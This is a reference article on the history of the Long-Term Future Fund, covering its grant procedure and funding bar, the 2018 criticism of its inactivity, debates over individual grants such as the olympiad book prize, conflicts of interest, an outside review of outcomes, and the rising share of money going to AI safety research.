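# The Long-Term Future Fund's grant reports and their AI safety priorities, 2018 to 2026

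## How the fund worked and how its reporting began

The Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF) was a charitable fund that used pooled donations to make grants for work meant to improve the long-term future. It ran from 2017 until its managers announced its closure in August 2026. Many of its grants went to individuals, often people early in their AI safety careers. Its managers also published payout reports, which listed the recipients, amounts and purposes of grants from a particular round or period and gave reasons for some or all of them.

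The fund came out of effective altruism, a movement whose members use evidence and argument to try to work out how to do the most good with their money and time. Many of them accept longtermism, the view that improving the long-term future is a key moral priority, because far more people may live in the future than are alive now. Longtermists worry most about existential risk, the risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's potential. In December 2020 the fund's managers described their target as "global catastrophic risks, especially potential risks from advanced artificial intelligence and pandemics", a broader category that includes disasters humanity would survive.

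In AI, the fund paid for technical AI safety, which is research on making AI systems behave as intended and avoid catastrophic harm. It also paid for AI governance, which is work on the laws, policies and institutions that shape how people build and use AI. A good deal of money went to field-building, meaning courses, camps, videos and websites that bring people into this work and support them in it.

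The LTFF was one of four funds on EA Funds, a donation platform that the Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA), a charity, opened in February 2017. Vaughan (2017), in *EA Funds beta launch*, compared them to mutual funds. A donor chose how to split a gift between global health, animal welfare, the far future and the effective altruism community, and a manager who knew the field then picked the recipients. The funds were meant to let donors and managers specialise. To give well, a donor has to know which problems matter, which remedies work, which charities carry them out best and which of those still need money. Vaughan thought donors should spend their effort on the first question, where values differ most, and leave the others to people who already worked on them full-time.

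The first donors were mostly individuals. EA Funds' *Update on Effective Altruism Funds* records 403 donors across the platform in its first months, and $118,342 in donations to the LTFF. Larger donors came later. In *July 2021*, Bergal, Habryka and colleagues reported $675,000 from Jaan Tallinn. By 2023, about 40% of all the money the fund had received had come from Open Philanthropy, a large foundation active in the same areas.

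### From application to payment

The Long-Term Future Fund's procedure changed over the years. The clearest description dates from 2023, when the fund explained to donors how it ranked projects. Applicants at first submitted proposals during set rounds, but from 2021 they could apply at any time. One fund manager, the principal investigator for that application, assessed the project's likely benefits, drawbacks and cost, and scored it from −5 to +5. Other managers could then add their own scores. If the average passed a threshold, the managers approved the grant.

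That threshold is the funding bar, and it depended on how much money was available. It was 2.0 before November 2022, 2.5 from then until July 2023, and 2.9 after that, as donations ran short. The scores were rough because managers mainly wanted to know whether an application would clear the bar, so they took less care over the exact score of one that was plainly good or bad. Between March 2022 and March 2023 they received 878 applications and funded 263, for about $9.1 million.

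The managers' approval was only a recommendation. Donations legally belonged to CEA, and Vaughan warned donors at the launch that CEA's trustees had to approve each payment. This check mostly concerned charity law and rarely blocked a grant. *Our grantmaking process* reports that almost all approved applications passed the equivalent stage at the ARM Fund, a related fund with some of the same managers. CEA did sometimes refuse, and the Long-Term Future Fund's *April 2019* (2019) lists two recommendations that it turned down. EA Funds separated from CEA in 2020, although both stayed within a parent charity, the Effective Ventures Foundation. In April 2025, EA Funds announced that it was merging with CEA.

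Once a grant was approved, it was paid and written up in a report. By the time of the Long-Term Future Fund's *November 2020* (2020), managers were showing every write-up to the grantee before publishing it. From 2021, grantees could decline a public report. EA Funds explained that several people had not applied because they did not want one, some because they feared it would harm their job prospects and others because they were asking for help with their mental health.

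The managers were mostly part-time, and for years they were volunteers. In *Closing the LTFF*, the fund's outgoing lead described this as a deliberate choice to rely on people who spent most of their week doing the kind of work they were funding.

### One enthusiast and two doubters

A grant to Alignment Ecosystem Development (AED), a field-building nonprofit, shows how the managers handled disagreement. Zhang, Parikh and colleagues described it in the payout report for May 2023 to March 2024. AED had built, taken over or helped to maintain about 15 projects, including a map of AI safety organisations and a site that answers newcomers' questions. It received $99,330 for one year, of which $66,000 paid for the equivalent of 1.25 full-time staff and the rest covered software, web domains and other costs.

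The principal investigator strongly supported the grant. Two other managers studied it in detail and were not convinced that it was good enough to fund. Oliver Habryka, a manager since 2018, was excited about the grant because of the past work of AED's leaders, though not especially about any single project in the bundle. He had heard of many people whom the leaders had helped, and he believed that good infrastructure work often consists of diffuse support that is hard to document. One leader, for instance, had helped moderate the online community around Robert Miles's AI safety videos. Other managers worried that AED was taking on too many projects. They also questioned the quality of its work and feared that newcomers who first encountered AI safety through these sites might come away unimpressed with the field.

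The managers voted on the grant and it passed. Zhang and colleagues add that the fund generally leaned towards making a grant when one manager was very excited about it and the others were more neutral. The managers preferred such a grant to one that they were all happy with but nobody was thrilled by.

The rule rests on hits-based giving, which means accepting that most grants will achieve little because a few may achieve a great deal. In a hypothetical case, one project has a one-in-twenty chance of producing 100 units of good, and another is certain to produce 3. The first is worth more on average, at 5 units, but a committee that wants every member to feel comfortable will tend to pick the second. If unusual projects tend to excite one person and puzzle the rest, strong individual excitement is a better sign of a possible hit than general approval.

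Averaging the scores works against a grant that only one manager strongly favors. With the bar at 2.9, a grant passes if three managers each give it a 3, but fails if one gives it a 5 and the other two give it a 1, since the average is then 2.3. A lone enthusiast can get a grant through only if lukewarm colleagues abstain or raise their scores out of deference. Zhang and colleagues give no scores for AED, so an outsider cannot tell why the vote passed.

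A more basic weakness of the rule is that the manager most enthusiastic about an uncertain project is also the most likely to have overrated it, and the more managers look at an application, the more likely it is that one of them will overrate it. The rule also assumes that a failed grant loses only the money. AED fits the rule badly. The two doubters had looked closely and were still unpersuaded, which is a stronger signal than neutrality, and one of the worries was about harm to the field. Steady upkeep of websites is also not an obvious long shot. Habryka made a better argument for the grant, based on a record of useful help, but it depended on knowledge that donors had no way to check.

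The managers had a partial remedy. Answering questions about repeat funding from the Long-Term Future Fund, one manager explained that the bar for renewals tended to be higher than for first grants, because a fund that backs projects unlikely to succeed should stop funding the ones that have failed.

### The complaint of 2018

None of this existed at the start, when Nick Beckstead, a grantmaker at Open Philanthropy, ran both the LTFF and the fund for the effective altruism community by himself. The Centre for Effective Altruism's *Introducing the EA Funds* (2017) disclosed that he was also a CEA trustee and that the community fund might give money to CEA. All four original funds had managers from Open Philanthropy or from GiveWell, a charity evaluator. CEA reasoned that they knew which gaps Open Philanthropy was leaving open, and that at worst, if donations only added to what the foundation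 already spent, the money would still do a lot of good. Vaughan conceded that the arrangement put more money under the control of a few people with similar views.

Early in 2018, Henry Stanley found $348,167 unspent in the LTFF (*EA Funds hands out money very infrequently*, 2018). On 22 July, Evan Gaensbauer posted a longer criticism, *The EA Community and Long-Term Future Funds Lack Transparency and Accountability* (2018), on the EA Forum, the movement's main discussion site. In almost a year and a half, the LTFF had made one grant, of about $14,000, to the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative. CEA staff had twice promised updates that did not come. Gaensbauer wrote that the fund now held over $1 million, and he asked donors to stop giving to it until CEA produced a plan or found more managers.

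Two of his points were hard to answer. The first was that the managers of the global health and animal welfare funds had equally demanding jobs but still made grants and replied to donors. The second was that the LTFF's web page had carried a warning to donors that the manager would probably keep funding newer organisations, while Beckstead had said in April that he expected to support established ones he already knew.

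Beckstead replied in the comments that he had put his time into Open Philanthropy, which had far more money and could make most of the grants he wanted to make. He regretted that the web page said "likely" when "may" would have been more accurate. He had also just recommended grants that would empty both funds.

Those grants, paid on 15 August, appear in EA Funds' *July 2018* (2018). The LTFF's share came to $917,002, divided among four organisations:

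| Recipient | What it does | LTFF grant |
|---|---|---|
| Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) | Technical AI safety research | $488,994 |
| Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR) | Training in reasoning | $174,021 |
| CEA | Here, a project to expand academic research on longtermism and global priorities | $162,537 |
| 80,000 Hours | Career advice | $91,450 |

Beckstead used the same text, a paragraph and four bullet points, to explain both funds' grants. He suggested that the recipients spend the money on saving staff time, for example through better electronics or childcare. He set the amounts roughly in proportion to staff numbers, with some extra for MIRI, and ruled out university groups because their regulations would make such spending difficult. He referred readers to Open Philanthropy's write-ups for his opinion of each organisation.

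One anonymous critic on the Forum thought the explanation could have been written in three minutes. That is a little unfair, given the longer write-ups elsewhere. The main problem was the argument, because Beckstead wrote that these organisations were much less short of money than before, which is a reason to fund others instead. Donors had also given money for a specialist's search, which produced four names that most of them could have guessed.

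The Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA) had begun to replace Beckstead before the complaint. Its August update, *EA Funds* (2018), announced that he was stepping down. He had told CEA in April that he was interested in leaving, and the search for successors had begun in late May. CEA admitted that it had given the platform low priority earlier in the year and regretted not being more open about this. It explained that the balances it published in March had included money that never arrived, some of it from people who were only testing the donation page. It also withdrew an earlier claim to donors, saying it no longer expected the funds to beat the choices of well-informed individuals in every case.

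So public pressure did not cause Beckstead's departure, but it probably shaped the changes that followed. On 27 October, the Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA) introduced the new LTFF committee in *Announcing new EA Funds management teams*. A reader complained that community members had foreseen these problems long before. The reply was that feedback from donors and the community had inspired the changes "to a large degree". Matt Fallshaw, an entrepreneur, chaired the committee. Its other members were Helen Toner, Oliver Habryka, Matt Wage and Alex Zhu, with Beckstead and Jonas Vollmer as advisers. CEA wanted several managers in order to widen the range of views and contacts, and to leave someone with time to write fuller reports. It set three grant rounds a year, in November, February and June.

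### The first committee report

The committee had only a few weeks before its first deadline. The Long-Term Future Fund's *November 2018* (2018) covers five grants totalling $95,500, chosen from more than 50 applications. MIRI received $40,000, and Ought, a nonprofit testing AI alignment ideas in practical applications, received $10,000. A summer school on AI safety received $21,000, and an informal AI safety meeting alongside a major machine learning conference received about $4,500. Ozzie Gooen received $20,000 for an online forecasting community. Nearly four-fifths of the money went to AI safety, split between research organisations and field-building.

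Each grant now had its own paragraph of reasons, a clear improvement on July. The paragraphs were short, and some relied on information readers could not see. The committee backed the summer school partly on "private knowledge some of us have about participants and their experiences". It gave its largest grant to MIRI while Fallshaw was splitting his working time between MIRI and his home in Melbourne. CEA had disclosed that tie in October, but the committee did not mention it in its paragraph on the grant.

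On 20 December, the Long-Term Future Fund (2018) held a public session where donors could question its managers. Habryka had spent about 12 hours investigating applications for the round, and the committee said it had strongly felt the lack of time. When asked for his criteria, Habryka declined to offer a scoring scheme. He would judge each plan by his own understanding of what mattered and whether the plan would work, and he accepted that this made his decisions harder for applicants to predict. Written reasons matter more with this approach because donors have no published standard to hold the managers to. Habryka wrote many of these explanations at great length the following April.

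Another questioner estimated the cost of the managers' time. Five people each working 150 hours a year at $300 an hour would cost $225,000, perhaps a quarter of what the fund gave away. The estimate was rough, but it illustrates a difficulty with small grants, which can take as much investigation as large ones. The fund went on to make many small grants. EA Funds reports more than 820 grants since 2017, worth just under $35 million in total. The average is about $42,000, less than a tenth of what Beckstead gave MIRI in July 2018.

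## The April 2019 report: long rationales and a disputed book grant

Almost 100 people and organisations applied for the fund's first round of 2019, and the managers recommended 23 grants. An unexpected donation of about $715,000 had arrived after the first deadline, so they had reopened applications for two more weeks. The Long-Term Future Fund (2019) posted the recommendations, which totalled $923,150, on the EA Forum. The official payout report lists $875,150 for 21 grants because the fund never paid two of the 23. The unpaid grants were $20,000 for Lauren Lee, a former rationality instructor, and $28,000 for a plan to give a Harry Potter novel to young mathematicians.

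The fund did not sort the grants by subject, so this reference groups the paid grants below by their stated purpose.

| Purpose | Grants | Amount | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI work | 12 | $381,900 | 44% |
| Rationality and community | 4 | $250,000 | 29% |
| Forecasting | 3 | $167,000 | 19% |
| Psychology | 1 | $50,000 | 6% |
| Biosecurity | 1 | $26,250 | 3% |

Of the AI money, $220,000 went to technical research, $87,900 to strategy and governance, and $74,000 to field-building. AI's share was well down on the previous November, when it took nearly four-fifths of a much smaller sum. A single grant of $150,000 to CFAR, the reasoning-training organisation, and Habryka's view of what the field lacked both explain a good part of the fall. He thought people trying to improve the long-term future were still confused about which problems needed solving and what would count as progress, and that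 better forecasting tools and habits of argument might help. He also credited CFAR's workshops with helping to build a community that could assess the case for AI risk, which was hard to test by experiment.

The manager most in favor of a grant usually wrote the rationale for it, and the level of detail varied widely. Habryka wrote the rationales for $601,000 of the money paid, often at essay length and with a list of his concerns. He wanted to give his actual reasons, even where he could have offered "more publicly defensible" ones. Matt Wage wrote only a few sentences for each of his grants, which totaled $166,250. For $40,000 to Shahar Avin, who ran role-playing exercises about AI strategy, Wage cited Avin's past work and recommendations from "multiple people we trust".

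### What persuaded the managers

Alex Turner, a third-year doctoral student in computer science, received $30,000 to spend less time teaching and more on AI safety. He worked on impact measures, which are ways to define and limit how much an AI system changes its surroundings. For example, an AI told to make paperclips should stop at a few thousand rather than turn everything within reach into paperclips. Habryka thought this research very unlikely to solve the central problems of AI alignment, and several researchers he had spoken to agreed. He also worried that funding it might draw attention away from better approaches.

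Habryka recommended the grant because of how Turner worked. Turner had read and publicly reviewed a long list of mathematics textbooks, tackled open problems before finishing his preparation, and asked for criticism early. Habryka also deferred to other researchers who were excited by the impact measures, and said he would probably not have made the grant, or not one so large, without their enthusiasm. He did not name them, so donors could not tell whose judgement he had relied on.

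Habryka admired MIRI but gave it only $50,000, about a tenth of Beckstead's grant the year before. He compared its ambitions to the work of Turing and von Neumann, praised its staff for working on alignment when the subject offered neither money nor status, and cited a MIRI algorithm that assigns sensible probabilities to mathematical statements before anyone has proved them. But MIRI already had solid funding, so he expected an extra dollar to do less there than elsewhere.

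Habryka then argued against his own position. If a few organisations achieve far more than the rest because of lasting qualities, such as their staff and choice of problem, they should remain good places to give well after their basic needs are covered. But he doubted that he could reliably identify the best organisations. He also argued that funders would learn more by spreading their grants around, and that too much money can make an organisation hire badly or lose focus. He ended by saying he was confused about what more money for MIRI would achieve.

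CFAR received three times as much, although Habryka had more serious doubts about it. Its founding staff had left, and he believed those who remained had lost interest in the introductory workshops he valued most. But CFAR had skipped its usual fundraiser after mishandling a community dispute, and without a grant it might have had to lay people off. In both cases the amount matched the organisation's need for money more closely than it matched Habryka's opinion of the organisation. When a commenter asked why he had attached no conditions, he replied that organisations tend to do the minimum to satisfy conditions and become less open with their funder.

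Alex Zhu gave readers much less explanation to examine. He recommended $30,000 each for three independent researchers doing what he called deconfusion research, which tries to make vague ideas about AI safety precise enough to work with. Nikhil Kunapuli studied ecosystems and evolution to learn how a system can explore safely and cope with change. Anand Srinivasan wanted to prove what particular AI systems can and cannot represent internally. For instance, a program that can only represent positions in a board game cannot plan a takeover. David Girardo used neuroscience and several branches of mathematics to study how abstract concepts build on one another.

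For all three, Zhu wrote that the research direction was promising and that he learned a lot about AI safety whenever he talked with the person. He added that MIRI researchers would assess the results. He disclosed that he had co-founded a software company with Srinivasan. He listed no concerns about any of the three, and only Girardo had a named outside recommendation. These were the hardest AI grants in the round to check, but they drew little comment on the Forum, where readers argued mostly with the manager who had written the longest rationales.

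### The olympiad books

*Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality* is a fan fiction novel of about 2,000 pages by Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI, in which Harry approaches magic as a scientist would. Mikhail Yagudin proposed giving it as a prize to about 650 participants in two competitions, the 2019 European Girls' Mathematical Olympiad and the 2020 International Mathematical Olympiad. Each set would fill four hardback volumes, and the proposal would cost $28,000, or about $43 per participant.

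Habryka based his case on the book's effect on readers, the choice of audience and the competence of the team. He reported that a substantial number of leading people in the community had joined after reading the book, including some of the round's grantees and managers. Its characters formed hypotheses and dropped them when predictions failed, and readers could solve its mysteries in advance by reasoning the same way. He favored the audience because olympiads select strongly for intelligence and teenagers have not yet settled on a university or a career. The team was the weakest part of the argument, because Habryka did not know Yagudin and had no strong endorsement of him. He was reassured that Yagudin was in contact with people who had already distributed the book successfully.

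Hundreds of thousands of people had read the book, and a count of those who later joined the community does not show how many readers did not. It also cannot separate the book's effect from the interests that led people to pick it up.

The most detailed criticism came from a commenter named Morgan, who argued that neither evidence nor careful analysis supported the grant. Morgan said that Peter Singer's *The Life You Can Save* was more relevant and much cheaper if the aim was to recruit for effective altruism, and that a talk by Singer was free online. If the grant was meant to teach reasoning, Morgan argued, olympiad medallists needed it less than almost anyone. Morgan also thought that someone had promised the organisers books before there was money to buy them, and that a newcomer told that EA Funds was the place for effective donations would be dismayed to find this grant on the list.

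Yagudin replied to the point about promises that he had only asked the organisers whether they would like the books if he found a sponsor. Ben Pace, another commenter, responded to the point about reasoning. He had known students at Oxford who could calculate very well but could not apply their mathematics to a practical problem, and he thought the book taught some of what they lacked.

Habryka denied wanting to recruit anyone. He thought it would be "actively bad" to persuade school pupils to join the movement, and he wanted them to think better and to think about the long term. The competition organisers had read the novel and liked it, but would have seen Singer's book as advocacy. He pointed out that the fund already warned donors on its web page about its preference for early-stage projects, and he promised to keep arguing for grants that looked strange.

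These replies settle the matter of the alleged promise and explain why cheaper books were not a real alternative, but they don't establish whether the grant was good value. Habryka asserted that a good first impression on a top competitor was easily worth $50, but he never estimated how many recipients would read the book or do anything differently afterwards. His denial about recruitment is also hard to reconcile with his first argument, that readers had gone on to join the community.

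Others feared that fan fiction would make the movement look unserious. Several suggested sending only the opening chapters, since 2,000 pages might put people off. Habryka preferred the full set because it made a more impressive prize and its owners could lend it out.

A private donor took on the cost of the book grant before CEA had decided whether to approve it, so the fund's donors did not pay for the books.

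### Lauren Lee's grant

CEA refused Lee twice. She had taught at CFAR for about two years, left after burning out, and wanted a year to think about rationality, test new projects and help others avoid burnout. Habryka argued that low salaries in the field left people without savings when a job ended badly. He relied on favourable reports from people he trusted, and said he would be unlikely to support a renewal without an exciting new project.

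Critics on the Forum replied that someone with two years in the field should have more concrete results. One suspected that Bay Area organisations had a habit of paying their own members for doing little. Another accepted that people who burn out deserve support but doubted that it should come from a fund for the long-term future.

According to the Long-Term Future Fund, Lee's first request did not meet the legal requirements for grants to individuals. The managers recommended a revised version in the next round, which the Long-Term Future Fund's *August 2019* (2019) covers. CEA judged that it fell outside the fund's historical scope, and a private donor paid instead. The boundary was not obvious, since in April the fund had paid Tegan McCaslin $30,000 largely to cover her living expenses while she looked for the right job, although she had at least applied to do research on AI forecasting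 and strategy.

### Who the managers knew

McCaslin's grant is also relevant to the charge that the fund favoured insiders, because Habryka defended the grant partly on the ground that she was one. She had spent several years among people working on existential risk. He reasoned that an equally able outsider would need a few years to learn the community and earn its trust, so helping McCaslin was cheaper.

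Some ties were closer. Connor Flexman, who received $20,000 for independent research, lived in the same group house as Habryka, the main person behind his grant. Habryka disclosed this and admitted that he had not seen outside evidence that clearly proved Flexman's competence. Habryka was also technically an employee of CFAR, which provided operational support to LessWrong, the discussion site he ran. He disclosed this in an edit to the Forum post and admitted that working so closely with CFAR made him slightly more hesitant to criticise individuals there.

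Habryka conceded that the grants leaned towards people the managers had dealt with before. The first reason he gave for rejecting applications was that a plan looked good but he did not have time to assess the applicant. He denied that applicants needed to know a manager. He had never interacted directly with about 6 of the 14 grantees he had written up, though someone on the team usually knew somebody who knew them. A record of sensible public writing or a referral from a respected outsider could also earn trust. When a commenter guessed that most of the managers lived in the Bay Area, he replied that he was the only one, and that CEA had chosen the managers because they had separate networks.

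He estimated that a manager needed at least 5 and often 10 extra hours to vet a stranger properly, including interviews, references and a closer look at the plan. Without that work, he expected the average grant to do more harm than good. Vetting every plausible applicant this way would have added 250 to 500 hours to the round, more than volunteers with full-time jobs could spare.

His critics answered that the fund should pay for the time. One thought it quite reasonable for two people to work full-time for a month to give away nearly a million dollars. Another proposed spending about 5% of the fund's money on staff, including a permanent secretariat. Five per cent of the $923,150 recommended is about $46,000. A commenter had calculated that Habryka was valuing CEA staff time at about $85 an hour, and at that rate 500 hours would cost $42,500, which is within that budget.

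Habryka's better reply was that few candidates had a record of good judgement in this area, and nearly all of them already had demanding jobs. He noted that larger funders also had few staff relative to the sums they gave away, and he was open to hiring a part-time assistant. An assistant might have eased the problem considerably, since checking references and conducting first interviews do not require such rare judgement. The charge is therefore accurate about how the round worked, and the managers knew that outsiders with good plans lost out because nobody had time to look at them.

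The fund was also awkward for people who needed less than $10,000, its minimum grant. Habryka estimated that each grant cost CEA roughly $2,000 to administer. A commenter objected that a $5,000 project could easily be worth that overhead, and that the minimum encouraged people to ask for more than they needed.

### Answers to rejected applicants

Habryka offered public feedback to any unsuccessful applicant who asked for it in the comments. Funders rarely do this, and the answers show priorities that readers could not learn from a list of grants.

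He said of the application from the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, a small research group, that he was "broadly not super excited about reaching out to policy makers at this stage". He thought the community did not yet understand the risks well enough, but he said policy was outside his expertise and his overall view of the application was positive. Seth Baum, who led the institute, replied that people who do no policy work are often the most nervous about it, and suggested sending proposals on unfamiliar subjects to outside reviewers.

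Two other applicants wanted to prepare for disasters that humanity might survive. The researcher Denkenberger proposed studying how to feed people if a solar storm or cyberattack disabled electricity. He cited models that gave more than 95% confidence that such work would do more good per dollar than additional AI safety work. Habryka was not persuaded that food shortage after a collapse was the right problem to focus on. Jeffrey Ladish applied for funding to spend five months investigating how civilisation might be rebuilt, and Habryka asked him whether a catastrophe that spared even a tenth of humanity would prevent a recovery. Ladish looked into rebuilding for a couple of months anyway. He concluded that most collapses would be temporary and that governments were best placed to speed up rebuilding, then moved on to other risks.

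Giving feedback in public also let people correct the fund. The EA Hotel in Blackpool gave people working on effective altruism projects cheap or free lodging, and Habryka had criticized it for seeking newspaper coverage. Greg, who ran the hotel, replied that reporters had turned up uninvited and that the hotel had since declined about 20 media requests. Habryka withdrew most of the criticism and said he would probably recommend a grant in the next round.

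This openness depended heavily on one unpaid volunteer. Some commenters warned that harsh attacks on detailed reasons would lead future managers to write less. Others thanked Habryka, and one said the write-ups had raised their opinion of the whole fund even though they disagreed with some of the grants. Habryka said he was happy with the reception, but he did not have time to write a longer assessment of it.

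### How the grants turned out

Two years later, an outsider, Sempere (2021), searched Google, LessWrong and the EA Forum for traces of each project from the November 2018 and April 2019 rounds for *2018-2019 Long-Term Future Fund Grantees*. He aimed to get most of the value of a full evaluation in a fraction of the time, and generally did not contact grantees.

| Outcome | Grants | Money |
|---|---|---|
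| More successful than expected | 6 | $178,500 |
| As successful as expected | 5 | $147,250 |
| Not as successful as hoped | 3 | $80,000 |
| Not successful | 3 | $110,000 |
| Very little information | 6 | $287,900 |

Of the 23 grants Sempere rated, 11 met or beat expectations. Excluding the six he could find little about, the figure is 11 of 17. His own estimate of the success rate was 30 to 40%, which part of him found disappointing, although he thought it might be about right for hits-based giving. The table can't be used to judge whether it is, because it counts a modest project that met its goals the same as one that changed the field, and the success of hits-based giving depends on whether any grants did the latter.

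The missing information matters more than the failures because it covers 36% of the money rated, the largest share of any category. Sempere at first took finding nothing online as a sign of failure, but when he followed up on some grants, he found work that was unpublished or hard to find. Even a favourable rating could rest on thin evidence. He judged that a $50,000 grant to Kocherga, a community centre in Moscow, had gone as expected, mainly because its organiser told him that the grant had kept the centre going until 2020 and that the centre now held 8 to 12 online events a week.

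The evaluation also had ties to the fund. Ozzie Gooen, who suggested the project, had received $90,000 from the fund over the two rounds, and the fund later paid Sempere too. Sempere left out five grants worth $195,000 because of possible conflicts of interest. He shared his individual ratings with some of the managers but published only two, because a mistaken rating could hurt someone who had taken a reasonable risk. He lists 28 grants, rated and unrated, but the fund paid only 26 in those rounds, so he seems to have included recommendations that CEA never funded.

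Sempere's most useful finding for a grantmaker was that people who had already done the kind of work they proposed did noticeably better. That supports Habryka's approach to Turner, who had produced research before he asked for money. It lends less support to relying on personal acquaintance, which Sempere did not test. However, a fund that waits for a track record favours people who can afford to work unpaid first.

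Sempere was surprised that neither the fund nor a large donor had done such a review already. When a commenter asked about follow-up in the April thread, Habryka had replied that the managers lacked the time and would examine past results when grantees applied for more money. He expected many to do so, but the plan would miss anyone who gave up and never applied again.

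## The November 2020 report: more AI research and the first anonymous grant

The April 2019 report gave long rationales for grants, but that November Habryka (2019) explained most of the round's 15 grants in a paragraph or two. He said the managers had lacked time because they were busy with internal restructuring, fundraising and a discussion of the fund's scope, and he planned to publish fuller explanations within a few weeks. By April 2020 he had not done so. He wrote that the pandemic had disrupted his plans, and he gave himself only about a 40% chance of writing at length about that round or the next.

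The shorter write-ups relied heavily on other people's opinions of the grantees. Habryka justified a $30,000 grant to John Wentworth, who was working on a theory of abstraction, in two sentences. He wrote that MIRI researchers had been excited by Wentworth's proposals and that senior people in the field had responded well to Wentworth's posts, but he did not explain what was good about the ideas.

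He had another reason for writing less. He told readers in April 2020 that he was giving the fund less time because he had become less excited about what it could add. He partly explained why in the fund's public question session that December. He thought pressure towards lower-risk grants had reduced the fund's expected value "by a lot", and that Alex Zhu's departure early in 2020 was a great loss in this respect. He had written a "long rant" for his colleagues but gave up on publishing a version because the fund kept changing. He later said he was more excited about the fund than he had been in a long time.

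Habryka was responding to a commenter who had noticed that none of the grants in the latest reports looked obviously bad. The same commenter had found several of the April 2019 grants suspicious, but had since come to think that quite a few of them were good. If managers approve only grants that seem sensible to donors at first glance, they miss some of the unusual grants that donors need specialists to find. Adam Gleave, a new manager, replied that grants donors can understand make the fund more accountable and attract more money. He added that he voted much as he would donate his own money.

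### New managers with AI backgrounds

Gleave had joined along with Asya Bergal. The managers wrote in the Long-Term Future Fund's *September 2020* (2020) that they had wanted people with strong backgrounds in AI safety and strategy, especially after Zhu left, and that they expected more good applications on those subjects. Matt Wage, who now chaired the fund, appointed both after each had completed a trial round. Gleave was a doctoral student at the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI), a safety research group at the University of California, Berkeley. Bergal worked at AI Impacts, a nonprofit that studies how AI is likely to develop.

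The September grants included $75,000 each for CHAI and AI Impacts, two organisations with ties to fund managers. Together they received 38% of the money. Gleave and Bergal each stayed out of the discussion and vote on their own organisation, and the managers disclosed this beside each grant. But this meant that the manager who knew each recipient best had no part in the decision. Habryka, who wrote the case for CHAI, was unsure how much it would achieve after Rohin Shah left, because he credited Shah with a large part of its impact.

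### How much of the money went to AI

The November 2020 round drew three times as many applications as the one before, and twice as many good ones, judging by the managers' average scores. The Long-Term Future Fund made ten grants worth up to $355,000 in total, plus a grant of up to $150,000 to Richard Ngo outside the usual schedule. Going by the grants' stated purposes, about $363,000 of the $505,000 was for AI work. Only about $28,000 of that was for governance, most of it for a project on the long-term challenges of using AI in the courts, with an organisation that advised India's Supreme Court. The rest of the AI money supported technical and conceptual research. Unlike in April 2019, none of the grants was specifically for AI field-building.

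| Report | Total | AI work | AI share |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2019 | $875,150 | $381,900 | 44% |
| November 2019 | $466,000 | $182,000 | 39% |
| September 2020 | $394,200 | $282,900 | 72% |
| November 2020 | $505,497 | $363,123 | 72% |
| May 2021 | $1,650,795 | $1,025,814 | 62% |

Two rounds this small cannot prove a trend, even though AI's share rose from 44% in April 2019 to 72% in November 2020. Without the largest grant in each round, the $150,000 for CFAR in April 2019 and Ngo's grant in November 2020, the shares would be 53% and 60%, and the gap would shrink from 28 percentage points to 7. AI's share had also been higher in November 2018 than in either round, so the rise depends on starting from April 2019. Some grants are also hard to classify. In April 2020, AI's share was anywhere from 37% to 57%, depending on how one counts two grants that combined AI with other subjects.

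The high shares in September 2020 and May 2021 make it more likely that the increase was real, but they don't show that the managers had changed their minds about what mattered, because managers can only choose among the applications they receive. Jonas Vollmer, by then head of EA Funds, said in the December session that few people applied for money to prevent pandemics, and that this was an important reason there were so few such grants.

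A donor in that discussion objected that the first sentence of the fund's web page mentioned AI and pandemics side by side, although by the donor's count the fund had given AI more than half of all its money and about 19 times as much as pandemics. Open Philanthropy had spent only about $1.50 on AI for every dollar on biosecurity. The donor also asked why most of the managers had AI backgrounds if the two causes were to be equals from then on. Gleave said the sentence described the fund's aims and would still be accurate if an excellent biosecurity proposal arrived. Vollmer worried that playing down pandemics would put off the few people who did apply.

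The donor had the stronger argument, because people deciding where to give need to know where the money usually goes. The managers had already heard similar feedback through a donor survey earlier in 2020, which found that some donors were surprised by the number of AI grants. EA Funds responded by removing the default allocation from its donation page so that donors had to choose funds themselves.

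### Kosoy, Ngo and Sharma

Vanessa Kosoy received $100,000 to work on a mathematical theory of artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can handle most intellectual tasks as well as people can, and of how to align it with human aims. Her approach draws on learning theory, the mathematical study of what a system can learn from experience. Habryka wrote that he did not fully understand her research agenda, so he relied mainly on references from researchers at MIRI, Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute and elsewhere. Almost all of them thought it worth pursuing, though not all considered it the most promising direction in the field. Habryka had found some of her other work useful, including her reviews of other people's research.

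Habryka was more excited about this grant than any other in the round. He thought technical work on AI risk was among the most valuable things to fund, but he had always struggled to find researchers he believed in. The references are weaker evidence than his enthusiasm suggests, since an expert can think a line of research worth pursuing without thinking it the best use of $100,000. Still, Kosoy had published dozens of posts that a sceptical reader could examine, and Habryka was open about how little of the agenda he could judge himself. Bergal (2023), in *Reflections on my time on the Long-Term Future Fund*, named Kosoy among the grantees who stood out, which is a favourable sign, though Bergal helped make the grant.

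Evan Hubinger, a guest manager, defended this kind of trust as a general principle in the Long-Term Future Fund's *May 2021* (2021). He argued that researchers who had done good work should have "a sort of tenure", so that they could follow ideas their funders did not find exciting. He was writing about a further $35,000 for Wentworth, although he liked that project as well. Wentworth wanted to test whether AI systems trained on the world would learn much the same concepts that people use. If they did, it might be easier to give them human aims. Four of the six managers gave the application the highest possible score.

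Ngo's grant was to pay for three years of a PhD at Cambridge. Many researchers expected future AI systems to be generally intelligent and to pursue large-scale goals, and Ngo argued that these beliefs rested on loose analogies with humans. Earlier arguments were based on modelling an AI as something that maximises a mathematical measure of value, and critics, including Ngo, thought these arguments drew conclusions the mathematics didn't support. He proposed to study how human intelligence developed and which parts of the comparison between humans and AI hold. Evolution, for example, selected people for having descendants, but people came to want many other things. Training might likewise produce an AI with goals other than the ones its developers intended.

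Bergal, who wrote the rationale, quoted Ngo's argument for the topic and added one sentence agreeing with it. She gave more weight to his record. He had worked as an engineer at DeepMind, and she knew of no better explanation of why AGI might be an existential threat than his. He had applied too late for the usual university funding, and without the grant he would have had to wait a year.

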